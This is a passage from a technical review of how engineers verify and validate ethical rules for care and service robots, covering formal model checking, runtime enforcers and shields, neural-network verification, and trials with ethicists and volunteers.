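Engineers can run these checks with SLEEC-TK, which Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) present in *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. It connects an editor for SLEEC rules to RoboTool and FDR. An engineer lists the rules that a design should obey, and the toolkit reports whether the design obeys each one. In the paper's example, the toolkit checks a model of ALMI against three rules. It also checks that the model can't get stuck,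 which is useful because a design that froze before any trigger occurred would satisfy every rule.

The developers tested the rule language on 199 rules and RoboTool on 52 models. These tests show that the parts work on varied input, not that anyone checked the 52 models against the 199 rules.

State-space explosion limits the size of design FDR can handle, and modelling time makes the problem worse. Measures can change at every tock, so each extra tock adds new combinations of values to explore. When Getir Yaman and colleagues multiplied the deadlines in their largest rule set by eight, the check for redundant rules didn't finish within six hours on a server with two terabytes of memory. They didn't run a similar experiment on designs, where checking time depends mainly on the design's complexity. They also note that FDR isn't optimised for timed models.

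A longer tock would help because each time limit would take fewer of them. The toolkit counts in seconds, so a four-minute limit takes 240 tocks, whereas the ALMI trace needs only a handful. The researchers suggest using the largest unit that divides every deadline exactly, though they hadn't implemented this. For example, one of the dressing robot's rules sets limits of 120, 90 and 60 seconds, depending on how cold the room is, and a 30-second tock would divide all three exactly.

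Engineers also have to give each numerical measure a finite range, and a careless choice can hide a fault. Getir Yaman and colleagues mention 0 to 35 as an example. One of their sample rules for the drone has an exception for temperatures above 35 °C, and a check limited to that range would never test it.

### From a verified model to a working robot

FDR checks the model, not the code, so programmers who write the code by hand can still introduce faults. Generating the code automatically reduces this risk, and Calinescu and colleagues point out that existing tools can translate a verified RoboChart model into code for simulation or deployment.

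Li and colleagues tested the approach on a robot that explores an arena while avoiding obstacles. One requirement was that the robot read its odometer, which measures distance travelled, immediately after detecting an obstacle. FDR found that an early design could change direction before taking the reading, and so might rely on an out-of-date distance. After the designers fixed this, RoboTool generated C++ code, which ran in a simulator and on two kinds of small robot. The checks took a couple of seconds per property on a desktop computer.

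Engineers still had to write the code that connects the generated program to each robot's sensors and motors, and set a different turning time for each robot. An infrared beacon disturbed the proximity sensors, so the robots swerved around obstacles that weren't there. The model treats every obstacle report as accurate, so checking the model could not have revealed this problem.

Li and colleagues also have not proved that the code generator is correct. Instead, they recorded what the robots did and used FDR to confirm that the model allowed it, which is good evidence only about those runs. At that time, the generator could handle only one state machine, so it couldn't have produced the code for the dressing robot, whose design runs several in parallel. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a physical firefighting drone that engineers have modelled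 in RoboChart, but still presents code generation that preserves the model's behaviour as a future possibility. Meanwhile, the drone's engineers generate tests from a digital model and compare the drone's observed behaviour with what they expected.

A proof about a design with deadlines also assumes that the real robot will meet them. The dressing robot's design allows 60 seconds for the support call, including dialling and connecting, so its tock-CSP model contains no execution in which the call takes longer. If the line is engaged and the call overruns, the real robot can break a rule that its design provably obeys.

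Calinescu and colleagues identify a related problem of traceability. Engineers have to connect the abstract terms in a rule to the robot's low-level actions. For example, CallEmergencySupport is a single instant in the model, but a real call involves dialling, waiting and speaking to someone. The engineers have to decide which of these moments counts as the call, and their choice changes what R3's four-minute limit requires.

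They also describe a mismatch of time scales. A robot processes sensor data and makes decisions in fractions of a second, while a person's consent may need renewing only after days or weeks. Suppose a resident agrees on Monday that the robot may call for help after any fall, and then falls on Thursday. The robot could rely on Monday's answer, which may no longer reflect what the resident wants, or it could ask again and wait half a minute for a reply, although in the model the answer is available at once. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that detailed simulations of the robot and its surroundings could help, but say researchers still have to work out how to link those simulations formally to the rules.

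## Enforcing the rules while the robot runs, including robots that learn

A care robot that passed every check before delivery can still break its rules a year later. The home may have changed a rule, a resident may have withdrawn a permission, or the robot may now recognise falls with a neural network that nobody has analysed. Some engineers therefore keep the rules in a separate program that monitors the running robot and changes its actions when they would break a rule. This method, called runtime enforcement, can't show in advance everything the robot will do, but it works even if the rest of the robot is too complicated to analyse.

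### What researchers can prove about neural networks

Researchers now prove properties of neural networks directly, but only if the network is small or the property is narrow, and the networks that control the newest robots are very large. In 2017, Charisi and colleagues had expected engineers to need a symbolic version of whatever a component had learned before they could verify it. They also doubted that anyone could formally verify a complete robot, because of its complexity and its learned components.

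A neural network is a long calculation. It turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, into output numbers, such as one score for "person" and another for "blanket", using parameters set by training. To verify a network N, an engineer describes the inputs of interest (P) and the bad outputs (Q). A tool then searches for an input x such that:

P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

If the tool shows that no such x exists, the network never gives a bad output for those inputs. Many tools take the whole set of inputs at once and calculate how high or low each intermediate number could go, stage by stage, up to the output. If the final range excludes every bad output, the property holds. Otherwise, the tool splits the inputs into smaller sets and repeats the calculation on each.

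Developers compare these tools at an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems, which include these:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance adviser for aircraft | 13,000 | The network gives acceptable turn advice over stated ranges of five flight measurements |
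| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel of a given image very slightly (by up to 1/255) doesn't change its label |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing selected pixels of a given image, from one to all 150,528, doesn't change its label |

Each problem has a time limit, about two minutes for the aircraft network, and a tool may not reach an answer in that time. The transformer problem uses shallow, narrow networks to make them easier to verify, and these networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Verifiers can have bugs too, but the scoring discourages wrong answers by deducting 150 points for each one and awarding only 10 for a right answer. Two researchers produced the second-place tool in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

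Most of the image problems concern robustness, which means that small changes to one image don't alter the network's answer. Robustness is useful in a camera network, but it doesn't show that the network recognises people on the floor. Proving that would require a formal description of every image that shows a person on the floor, and nobody has one. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists the specification of perception among the field's open problems.

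Size is a harder limit for robots driven by vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produce the robot's movements. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, consider these models far too large for existing verifiers, so they divide the robot's program in two. A large model condenses the images and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, picks the action from this list and readings from safety sensors, such as laser distance measurements. For the indoor robot they tested, the small network works out at roughly 2,000 parameters.

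They verify only the small network. They check that when the distance readings fall within a stated dangerous range, the network doesn't pick an action that is unsafe there, such as driving forward. This has to hold for every list of numbers the large model could send, including when that model has completely misread the scene.

With an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model as the large model, the verifier certified 91.2% of the small network's possible inputs in about 45 minutes. The certificate is statistical. The researchers set the tool to establish with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. For the remaining inputs, a runtime filter called a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. In simulation, the shield reduced violations from 2.7% to zero. It replaced only 1.13% of the robot's actions, yet the robot's task success rate fell from 80.1%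 to 68.2%.

The researchers also tested a version of the system on a physical wheeled robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, and a collision rate of 27.8% without it. It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way.

These are good results for collision avoidance, but the certified share is measured over all possible inputs, and a robot may spend much of its day encountering uncertified ones. The method also can't express a rule that depends on what objects are, such as Corsi and colleagues' example of not putting a glass near the edge of a table. "Call for help unless the person refuses" is even harder to express, because no distance reading corresponds to a refusal.

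The word "verifier" can also mislead in this literature. *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 works on robot learning, uses it both for checks against formal rules and for neural networks that assess whether an action looks right, although a favourable assessment from such a network is not a proof.

### A control loop around the robot

Even a complete proof can go out of date, because the robot may end up working in conditions its engineers didn't assume, or because experience, new laws or changing attitudes may alter the rules. The engineers then have to verify the robot again, and a regulator might also want to approve it again. Keeping the rules in a separate enforcer at least makes them easy to replace.

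De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built such an enforcer for SLEEC rules, which they call SLEEC@run.time. Their example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes. It leads exercise sessions, brings meals and answers requests for medical data, and nine rules govern how it does so. The enforcer repeats four steps:

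1. **Monitor.** It reads the robot's sensor data and converts them into the conditions that the rules mention, such as "the user is not exercising".
2. **Analyse.** It passes these conditions to a formal model of the rules, which works out which rules apply.
3. **Plan.** The model returns the resulting obligations, such as "encourage the user".
4. **Execute.** The enforcer translates each obligation into tasks and sends them to the robot's own control software, which gives them priority over whatever it had planned.

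The formal model is an abstract state machine, a description of a system's state together with if-then rules for updating it. At each step, all rules whose conditions hold take effect simultaneously. The model that runs is the same one the researchers analyse, so nobody has to rewrite the rules as program code and risk changing them. An administrator can upload a new version while the robot is working.

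The analysis is lighter than the exhaustive checks in earlier work on ethical robots. It includes running the model on random inputs, looking for rules that can never apply, and checking that certain conditions always hold, such as that the robot never has to open and close a door at the same time.

### A patient who stops exercising

Rule S2 applies during exercise sessions. When the patient isn't exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. Three defeaters can replace this response. Suppose the programme calls for ten squats and the patient stops after six:

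| Moment | Fewer repetitions than expected? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem from the exercise? | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient stops | Yes | No | No | Encourage the patient |
| The patient still hasn't resumed | Yes | Yes | No | Ask on its screen how the patient wants to continue |
| The patient reports a painful knee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Say that the session is suspended and alert a nurse |

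At the last of these moments, the monitor sends the model five facts: it is training time, the patient isn't exercising, the repetitions fall short, the robot has already given encouragement, and the patient has a physical problem. The model works through the defeaters in order and stops when it reaches a condition that is false or the end of the rule. If C₀ is the rule's trigger, C₁ to C₃ are the conditions of its defeaters and O₀ to O₃ are the matching responses, the robot has to perform:

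Oᵢ when C₀ ∧ … ∧ Cᵢ ∧ ¬Cᵢ₊₁

No condition follows the last response, so it requires only that all four conditions be true. They are, so the robot alerts a nurse.

This nested reading of "unless", which Troquard and colleagues proposed, has an awkward result here. If the patient completes all ten squats and then feels a sharp pain in the knee, C₁ is false, so the model doesn't evaluate the pain condition, and the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient stops at six because of the pain, the robot encourages them before doing anything else. In the original SLEEC language, the last true defeater alone decides the response, so the robot would have alerted a nurse in both cases.

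De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot would rule out a simple lack of motivation before interrupting a session. They argue that the robot's ordinary program should handle severe physical problems. This division of work is defensible, but it leaves the most dangerous case to software that the enforcer doesn't govern.

### Tests on two robots

To test the enforcer, the researchers generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions in the nine rules and worked out in advance what the robot should do in each. The enforcer gave the expected answer every time. The test program ran on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with little computing power, while the enforcer ran on a workstation connected over Wi-Fi.

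The robot received its obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. The formal model accounted for only 1.68 milliseconds of the average. In 5,500 further tests on artificial rule sets, the model's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it was still only about 15 milliseconds for 40 rules with two clauses each. These delays hardly matter for rules that allow minutes to respond.

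However, the timing stops when the robot receives the obligation, and fulfilling it can take much longer. The robot must first reach a state in which it can safely change tasks, so a robot carrying a tray may have to put it down.

The 750 correct answers show only that the enforcer applies the rules as their authors defined them. The test program supplied the conditions directly, in place of the robot's perception, and also stood in for the robot's actions. The tests therefore didn't test how often a real robot would notice that a patient had stopped exercising, or whether encouragement would be the right response.

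The researchers also ran only S2 on ARI, a humanoid robot that showed a patient an exercise and asked how to proceed. The prototype doesn't yet implement time limits, so it can't follow S2's requirement of a one-minute rest. The researchers also acknowledge that their rules may miss ethically important situations.

### Three ways to use rules with a learning robot

An enforcer leaves the robot's learned components as they are. Engineers can also use the rules to influence what the robot learns.

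The simplest way is to label examples. Calinescu and colleagues propose training ALMI on situations labelled as complying with its rules or breaking them, such as falls where the person does or doesn't agree to a call. Another way is to score how well the robot follows a rule. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, which measures how far a robot's behaviour satisfies or violates a formula. If the rule is to stay at least 0.5 metres from a resident, a run where the robot's closest distance is 0.7 metres scores +0.2, and one where it is 0.3 metres scores −0.2. Training can then favour behaviour with higher scores.

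Neither method guarantees what the robot will do in a new situation. Engineers can measure how often the trained robot obeys the rule in tests, but Drechsler and Plump point out that training that strongly discourages an action can still leave some chance that the robot takes it.

Filtering actions at run time gives a stronger guarantee, because the filter blocks any action that breaks a rule, whatever the robot has learned. This holds provided that the filter has correct information, implements the rule correctly and has a permissible alternative to offer. ALMI's designers combine filtering with training. The robot learns from labelled cases, and guardrails then constrain its decisions.

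The filter still needs checking. Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrail for R3' as blocking a call after a fall unless the person assents or something more urgent, such as a smoke alarm, takes priority. Taken literally, this also blocks the call when the person is unconscious, which is the fault R3' fixed. A programmer who worked from the description instead of the rule could easily reintroduce that fault.

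The most ambitious proposal, which Drechsler and Plump call Formal Raising, is to check the robot's choices throughout training. It builds on other researchers' argument that a language model should acquire values along with its knowledge, from the start of training. In each training situation, a program compares the possible actions by ranked concerns, much as the aircraft's agent compares plans. For example, if an attacker asks where someone is, a truthful answer endangers a life (priority 100) and a false one breaks the rule against lying (priority 50), so the program prefers the lie. The result can become a training example or a reward, and ties between actions could expose gaps in the rules long before the robot meets a resident.

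Drechsler and Plump report no training experiments. They wrote a short C program that compares actions, and they explain it through five worked examples. Given the ranking and the predicted consequences, the program is guaranteed to pick the preferred action or report a tie. This guarantee doesn't extend to a network trained on the results, and they call verifying the internals of an arbitrary language model unrealistic with current techniques. If the program stays in place after training and selects the robot's actions, it works as a filter and provides the same guarantee as one. Otherwise, the robot relies on carefully designed training, and nobody has yet tested whether that works better than training on labelled examples.

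A more established method applies a shield during training as well as afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes shields for reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error. The shield provably keeps the robot within rules written in temporal logic, even while it is learning. The proof depends on a simplified model of the robot's surroundings, and the workshop's participants say a correct and useful model is currently difficult to build. Modelling a conversation about whether someone wants help is much harder than modelling a corridor.

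For now, training combined with a filter seems the best choice. A robot that has learned to follow the rules should need fewer corrections, and even rare corrections can lower the success rate, as the drop from 80.1% to 68.2% shows.

### A fall that the robot doesn't see

All of these filters depend on the robot's perception, as do the proofs about its agent. If the camera software misses a resident on the floor, no rule is triggered and the enforcer does nothing. De Sanctis and colleagues call a robot's state "ethics-respectful" when none of its rules is triggered, assuming that the rules are complete. An enforcer that relies on the robot's perception would therefore classify its state as ethics-respectful while the resident lies on the floor.

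A better enforcer can't solve this problem. Suppose the camera software detects 98 of every 100 falls. Even a perfect enforcer will respond to only those 98, and it will log no violation for the other two.

One reply is to make the robot default to caution, as R3' does when a person doesn't answer. Designers could extend the same default to unclear answers, or have the robot go over and ask whenever it sees something that might be a person on the floor. This would cause more false alarms, and the robot would ignore some residents' refusals because they spoke too quietly.

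Such defaults help only once the robot has noticed something. A rule triggered by a clock would work even if it hadn't. For example, the robot could be required to look for a resident if it hasn't seen them move for two hours. This would eventually catch many of the missed falls, but a resident could spend two hours on the floor with a broken hip before the robot starts looking, and residents who value privacy may not want it to come looking at all.

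Another option is to add a second sensor. Patients in the rehabilitation example wear a smartwatch that sends their heart rate and activity to the robot. If the camera misses 2% of falls and the watch independently misses 5%, the two together will miss only 0.1%. But independence is doubtful, because a resident who takes off the watch for a bath, in a room with no camera, is covered by neither sensor where a fall is perhaps most likely.

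Engineers can also try to bound the error. The competition for neural-network verifiers includes a simplified object detector that works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. Verifiers check whether the detector still finds the object, with enough confidence, after any change to the image within a set limit. Such a proof would show that slight noise can't hide a person the detector has already found in that image, but it wouldn't cover someone lying in a different position or half under a table. Another problem in the competition deals with a more realistic distortion, but the images are handwritten digits.

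For everything else, the bound has to be statistical. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* suggests specifying that a perception component works with some probability, at least on data similar to its training data, and letting proofs about the rest of the robot assume this. The combined claim might be that the robot responds correctly to at least 98% of falls. That claim is useful, but it no longer applies if the robot moves to a home with dimmer lighting or patterned carpets missing from the training images.

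Corsi and colleagues have an easier task because their guarantee depends on a distance sensor that engineers can calibrate. No instrument measures whether a mumbled reply is a refusal, so engineers have to bound the robot's error in judging such replies through trials with people like those who will live with it.

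## Validating the rules and the robot's behaviour with people

A robot that perceives everything correctly and obeys every rule can still do the wrong thing, because the people who wrote its rules may not have foreseen their consequences. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher described a smart home from their own work that would have left its residents inside during a fire, even though they had given it a long-established ethical theory and sensible-looking values.

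### The smart home that would not evacuate

The house ran on Juno, the system for changing contexts described earlier. Juno can apply several ethical theories, and here it applied the principle of double effect, which originated in Catholic theology. The principle allows a person to cause some harm as a side effect of doing good, but not to intend the harm or use it as a means. For example, a doctor may give a dying patient a painkiller that also shortens their life, but may not kill the patient to end the pain.

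The developers wanted the house to respond to a fire at night by turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation. Dennis and Fisher give a simplified version of their model, which describes how one thing leads to another:

- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
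- People are safe if they leave or there is no danger in the house.

The model gives people's safety a value of 10 and the lights a value of −1, because the lights use electricity. It also records the purpose of each action. The purpose of the evacuation attempt is for people to leave, and that of turning on the lights is for the lights to be on.

Juno permits a combination of actions only if it meets five conditions. These are the results for turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation:

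| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself doesn't have a negative value | Yes | The model gives neither action a value of its own |
| 2. No intended consequence has a negative value | No | The house intends the lights to be on, which is worth −1 |
| 3. Some intended consequence has a positive value | No | The model gives no value to people leaving, and doesn't list their safety as intended |
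| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one | No | The lights (−1) are a means to people's safety (10) |
| 5. The total value is positive | Yes | 10 − 1 = 9 |

To decide whether one thing is a means to another, Juno works out what would happen without the first. If the lights were off on a dark night, nobody could see, so nobody would leave and nobody would be safe. The lights are therefore a cause of people's safety, and condition 4 forbids the plan. It would do so however small the lights' negative value was, even at −0.001.

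Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to condition 4, which they hadn't fully understood when they built the example. The printed model also fails conditions 2 and 3, though the failure of condition 3 may only result from the simplification. The other options are turning on the lights alone, attempting an evacuation in the dark and doing nothing. All three leave people in danger, so none has a positive total, and the house has no permissible option.

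The 2021 paper on Juno, which contains the proof that the house always responds to a fire by attempting an evacuation, leaves this example out, partly because its authors couldn't agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have no negative value, and the use of electricity would have a value of −1. People would still escape if the lights could shine without electricity, so using it is a side effect and not a means. This repair deals with conditions 2 and 4, but meeting condition 3 would also require listing people's safety as an intended consequence.

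The repair gives the right answer here, but it changes only how the event is described. The house still turns on the same lights and uses the same electricity. A modeller could excuse real harm in the same way. For example, if a robot shoves a bystander to reach a fire alarm, and the model lists "the bystander has moved" as the means and "the bystander is injured" as a further consequence, the injury counts as a side effect.

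The people affected by an explicit ethical system need to see what its rules make it do, as well as approve the rules. Some researchers argue that such a system can be correct by construction, with no need for further verification, if these people read its values and priorities and sign off on them. Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample. Residents could have agreed with every line of the model, since lights cost money and safety matters more. But they would have had to work through the five conditions to see that the house would let them burn, which the developers themselves had missed.

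### Checking the theory and checking the answers

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties that engineers can check into two kinds. The first kind states that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, usually by always choosing the option that the theory ranks as least unethical. The properties proved about the robot that followed Asimov's laws are of this kind. The smart home would also pass such a check, because it applied the principle of double effect correctly.

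A property of the other kind states what the system should do in a specific scenario, where people have already decided on the right answer. For the smart home, the property is that it always attempts an evacuation when there is a fire:

□ ( B fire → ◇ A evacuation_attempt )

Like the earlier check on where the aircraft lands, this one serves validation because it starts from what people want. The scenario can also be broad. Dennis and Fisher wanted the property to hold day and night, whatever else was true of the house, and a model checker can cover all those cases. A person testing by hand might easily have tested the house in daylight, when the lights aren't needed and condition 4 causes no trouble.

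Scenario checks work only where people agree on the answer. Dennis and Fisher discuss the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People disagree about several versions of the problem, and small changes in the story change their answers, so an engineer can't write a property for such a case without taking sides. The smart home's failure is an easy case, because nearly everyone values their life above a little electricity. A collection of easy cases like this could expose many serious faults.

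### The ethical Turing test

When the answer is less obvious, developers can ask ethicists. In an ethical Turing test, a machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. Charisi and colleagues trace the test to a proposal from 2000.

Anderson and Anderson ran such a test in 2014 on GenEth, their system that learns ethical principles from pairs of actions. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas of application. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of the 140 answers, or about 88%. One ethicist agreed with it on every question, and another on 21 of the 28 (75%). The researchers thought clearer wording would raise the overall figure.

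The result is encouraging but somewhat inflated, because the ethicist who agreed every time was the one who worked on the project, and some of the questions repeated cases from which GenEth had learned. Without that ethicist, the agreement rate falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%.

Charisi and colleagues add that every objection to Alan Turing's original test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, also applies to the ethical version. The most familiar objection is that a machine can imitate understanding without having it, so it could give an ethicist's answers for reasons that would fail badly on the next case. GenEth is less open to this objection than most systems because, as Dennis and Fisher explained in 2018, it can state how two options compare on each ethical feature and cite the principle behind its choice. An ethicist who disagrees can see where the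 disagreement lies.

An average also doesn't show how serious the disagreements are. A care robot that differs from the ethicists on 12% of questions might remind people slightly too often, or it might leave them on the floor after a fall. Because the questions describe each situation in words, the test doesn't check whether the robot would recognise the situation when it arose.

Later studies replaced the ethicists with ordinary readers. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes a survey in which 286 American adults compared ten pairs of moral explanations, each with one by a person and one by the language model GPT-4. The Decoder reports two more studies. In one, 501 adults rated explanations by an earlier model as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than people's. In the other, 900 participants judged advice on 50 dilemmas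 and generally preferred GPT-4o's advice to that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*.

These samples are much larger than the group of five ethicists, but the participants rated written advice. A well-written explanation can make a poor decision sound wise, and when a robot has to decide whether to override a refusal, people will judge it on what it does. Developers who want to validate a robot should therefore ask people about its actions, preferably before telling them its reasons.

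### Asking experts about behaviour and rules

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes an evaluation in which two ethicists rated the actions of a robot that reminds people to take their medicine. They rated four versions of the robot, each with a different character, in six cases, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Of the 48 ratings, 47 were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for repeatedly asking the user to take the medicine, which the other ethicist rated 3.

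The two ethicists gave identical scores in only 12 of the 24 comparisons, though they differed by more than one point just twice. They also gave similar scores to robots that behaved very differently in the same case, partly because the researchers had told them to take each robot's character and programmed rules into account. A high score might therefore mean that the robot did the right thing, or only that it did what one would expect of such a robot.

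Experts can also review the rules before anyone builds the robot. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics about the nine SLEEC rules for their robot in a rehabilitation centre. The researchers asked whether each rule would prevent unethical behaviour, whether it matched the principles attached to it, whether its labels (such as "legal" or "empathetic") were right, and whether any rules were missing. They revised the rules between interviews, so later experts saw improved versions.

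The interviews led to several changes. One rule covers the start of an exercise session, when a patient may want the door closed for privacy even though the room is too warm. Under the revised rule, the robot asks what the patient prefers. One expert proposed a new rule for patients who complain during exercise, and another refined it.

The experts disagreed most clearly about a rule on medical data. The robot shares a patient's data on request, unless the patient hasn't consented or the person asking isn't authorised. The researchers had linked this exception to the principle of autonomy. Two experts thought that it did protect autonomy, but a third objected that it merely states a legal requirement, and the researchers sided with the third. The robot behaves the same way under either label, but if the law changed to allow sharing without consent, a team might delete the exception unless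 they regarded it as a protection of autonomy.

De Sanctis and colleagues report that the experts found the rules generally clear and correct, and that the last one suggested only minor adjustments. This shows that the rules were stabilising, but the reviewers were a narrow group, chosen for convenience. All four worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods. The researchers interviewed no patients or nurses, who would be more likely to know whether a tired patient wants encouragement from a robot.

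### Comparing the rules with an expert standard

Developers have to interpret the opinions they gather in interviews. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, propose a more formal way to validate models of ethical decisions. They ask domain experts to help write a second model, called a validation referent, of what the robot should consider and decide, and then compare the robot's rules with it.

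The example is a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses medicine. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The robot uses the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition to estimate the risk of physical harm. It accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again immediately if it is high.

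The comparison showed that the robot's rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, which the experts considered important. In the experts' version, the robot accepts a refusal only if both the immediate risk and the long-term consequences are low. If those consequences are not low, it tries again later, even when the immediate risk is low. An ordinary check for contradictions and gaps had not revealed the omission, because the original rules were complete for the factors they included.

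Dyoub and Lisi added the missing factor and then ran two numerical tests. Each rule has a certainty factor that represents the experts' confidence in it. When a rule requires several conditions, the truth value of its conclusion is that of its least true condition multiplied by the certainty factor.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Severe (0.9) | Moderate (0.9) |
| Mental condition | Bad (0.8) | Good (0.8) |
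| Long-term consequences | Not used | Medium (0.8) |
| Expected result | "The risk is high" is above 0.7 | "Try again later" is above 0.7 |
| Calculation | min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72 | min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Outcome | Pass | Fail |

(The second calculation stops one step early. The rule for trying again later has its own certainty factor of 0.8, which would lower the result to about 0.51.)

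Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the robot's model still contains errors. But by this stage, its printed rules and certainty factors match those in the referent, so the experts have set a test that their own rules fail. The mistake could be in the rules, the certainty factors or the threshold of 0.7. The mismatch is useful because it gives the experts something specific to reconsider. It also shows that a referent needs checking before anyone treats it as the standard. Dyoub and Lisi leave how to build a referent to future work.

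### Handing over a table leg

Expert review can establish what a robot should do, but developers also have to confirm that the finished robot does it among people. Webster and colleagues provide the most detailed demonstration, using the combination of proof, simulation and experiment discussed earlier. Their task has little to do with ethics, but it shows how much a robot's actual behaviour can differ from what was proved about it.

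Their robot, BERT 2, hands a table leg to a person who is helping to assemble the table. It should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers set two targets for successful handovers, 95% for a factory and 60% for a laboratory. They then estimated the success rate in several ways:

| Stage | Method | Success rate |
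|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal model | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 100 simulated handovers | 80% |
| 3 | 100 handovers to 10 volunteers | 88% |
| 4 | 500 handovers in a revised simulation | 87.8% |
| 5 | Revised formal model | 88.0% |

The robot appeared ready for the factory when judged by the formal model alone. The model assumed that the robot never dropped the leg and that it could repeat a failed sensor reading until it got a good one or 100 seconds had passed. The first simulation showed that the robot could drop the leg, but overestimated how often. The simulated robot dropped it in about 20% of runs, while the physical robot dropped it in 3 of 100 trials of picking up and carrying the leg.

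In the experiments with volunteers, the robot dropped the leg twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times and lost track of the person's hand three times. Some volunteers had pulled more gently than the researchers expected. The revised simulation included these faults and revealed another when the robot's control program crashed in one of the 500 runs because its movement planner didn't respond in time.

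The researchers then corrected the formal model. More accurate sensor figures alone made almost no difference, because the robot could still repeat its readings. When they allowed only one reading per sensor and added the drops and the crash, the chance of success became:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.88

These are the chances that the robot detects the pull, locates the hand, keeps its grip and doesn't crash. The robot met the laboratory target but not the factory target.

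The final agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted the simulation and the formal model to match the failure rates in the experiments. They acknowledge that the matching totals overstate the simulator's accuracy. An experiment with new volunteers would be a better test of the revised models. The comparison was more useful for exposing faults such as the crash, which the researchers had never seen on the physical robot.

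The experiments also provided no evidence about the requirement that the robot keep hold of the leg if the person wasn't ready. The person was ready in all 100 handovers, because the volunteers had practised the task and been told to complete it, and eight of the ten had experience of robotics. A care robot most needs to be tested with people who aren't ready, don't understand or change their minds.

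### When the hardware can't meet the requirement

Sometimes a trial shows that the requirement itself has to change. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, studied a robot arm designed to catch old rocket parts in orbit. They wrote 20 requirements and generated programs to monitor some of them in simulation and on a physical arm in a laboratory.

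Two requirements held in simulation but failed on the hardware. The arm was supposed to pull its target 0.3 to 0.5 metres, but its safety mode stopped it sooner. The gripper was supposed to apply its maximum force of 180 newtons, which it could not always reach. The researchers lowered the minimum pull to 0.2 metres and accepted any force from 100 to 180 newtons, based on experiments and similar cases.

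This was reasonable because the original numbers mattered only for holding on to the target. When the researchers deliberately reduced the gripper's force to 40 newtons, the target slipped out and the monitors reported the violation.

Adjusting an ethical requirement in this way would be riskier. Suppose trials showed that a care robot usually takes six minutes to call for help after a fall, although its rule allows four. If the engineers changed the rule to six minutes, the robot would comply. But the people who agreed to four minutes may have had a medical reason, so they, not the engineers, should decide whether six is acceptable.

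*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists the transfer from simulation to hardware as an open problem for the debris robot. For the handover robot, the open problem is whether the combined method can work beyond narrowly defined tasks. A conversation with a distressed resident can go wrong in many more ways than a handover.

### Whose judgement counts

All these methods compare the robot with somebody's judgement, and people disagree. Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *GenEth*, argue that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles. They expect ethicists to agree in many of the areas where people are likely to use autonomous systems. If they are right, a set of agreed cases would give engineers a stable standard to check against. It would also protect people who had no say in how the owner set up the robot, such as visitors and staff.

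The Andersons' own test gives some reason for doubt. One ethicist agreed with GenEth on every question and another disagreed with it on seven, so the two disagreed with each other on a quarter of the questions. The wording may explain some of this disagreement, but the questions covered kinds of work that the researchers had chosen as suitable for their method.

Another option is to ask the public. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasts GenEth with the Moral Machine, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that collected judgements from 3 million participants about driverless cars that malfunction. They generally preferred the car to sacrifice someone if this would save more lives. A survey this large can show what most people think about a simple choice between groups of victims, but not that the majority is right or that a person in the minority should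 have to live with a robot that follows the majority's view.

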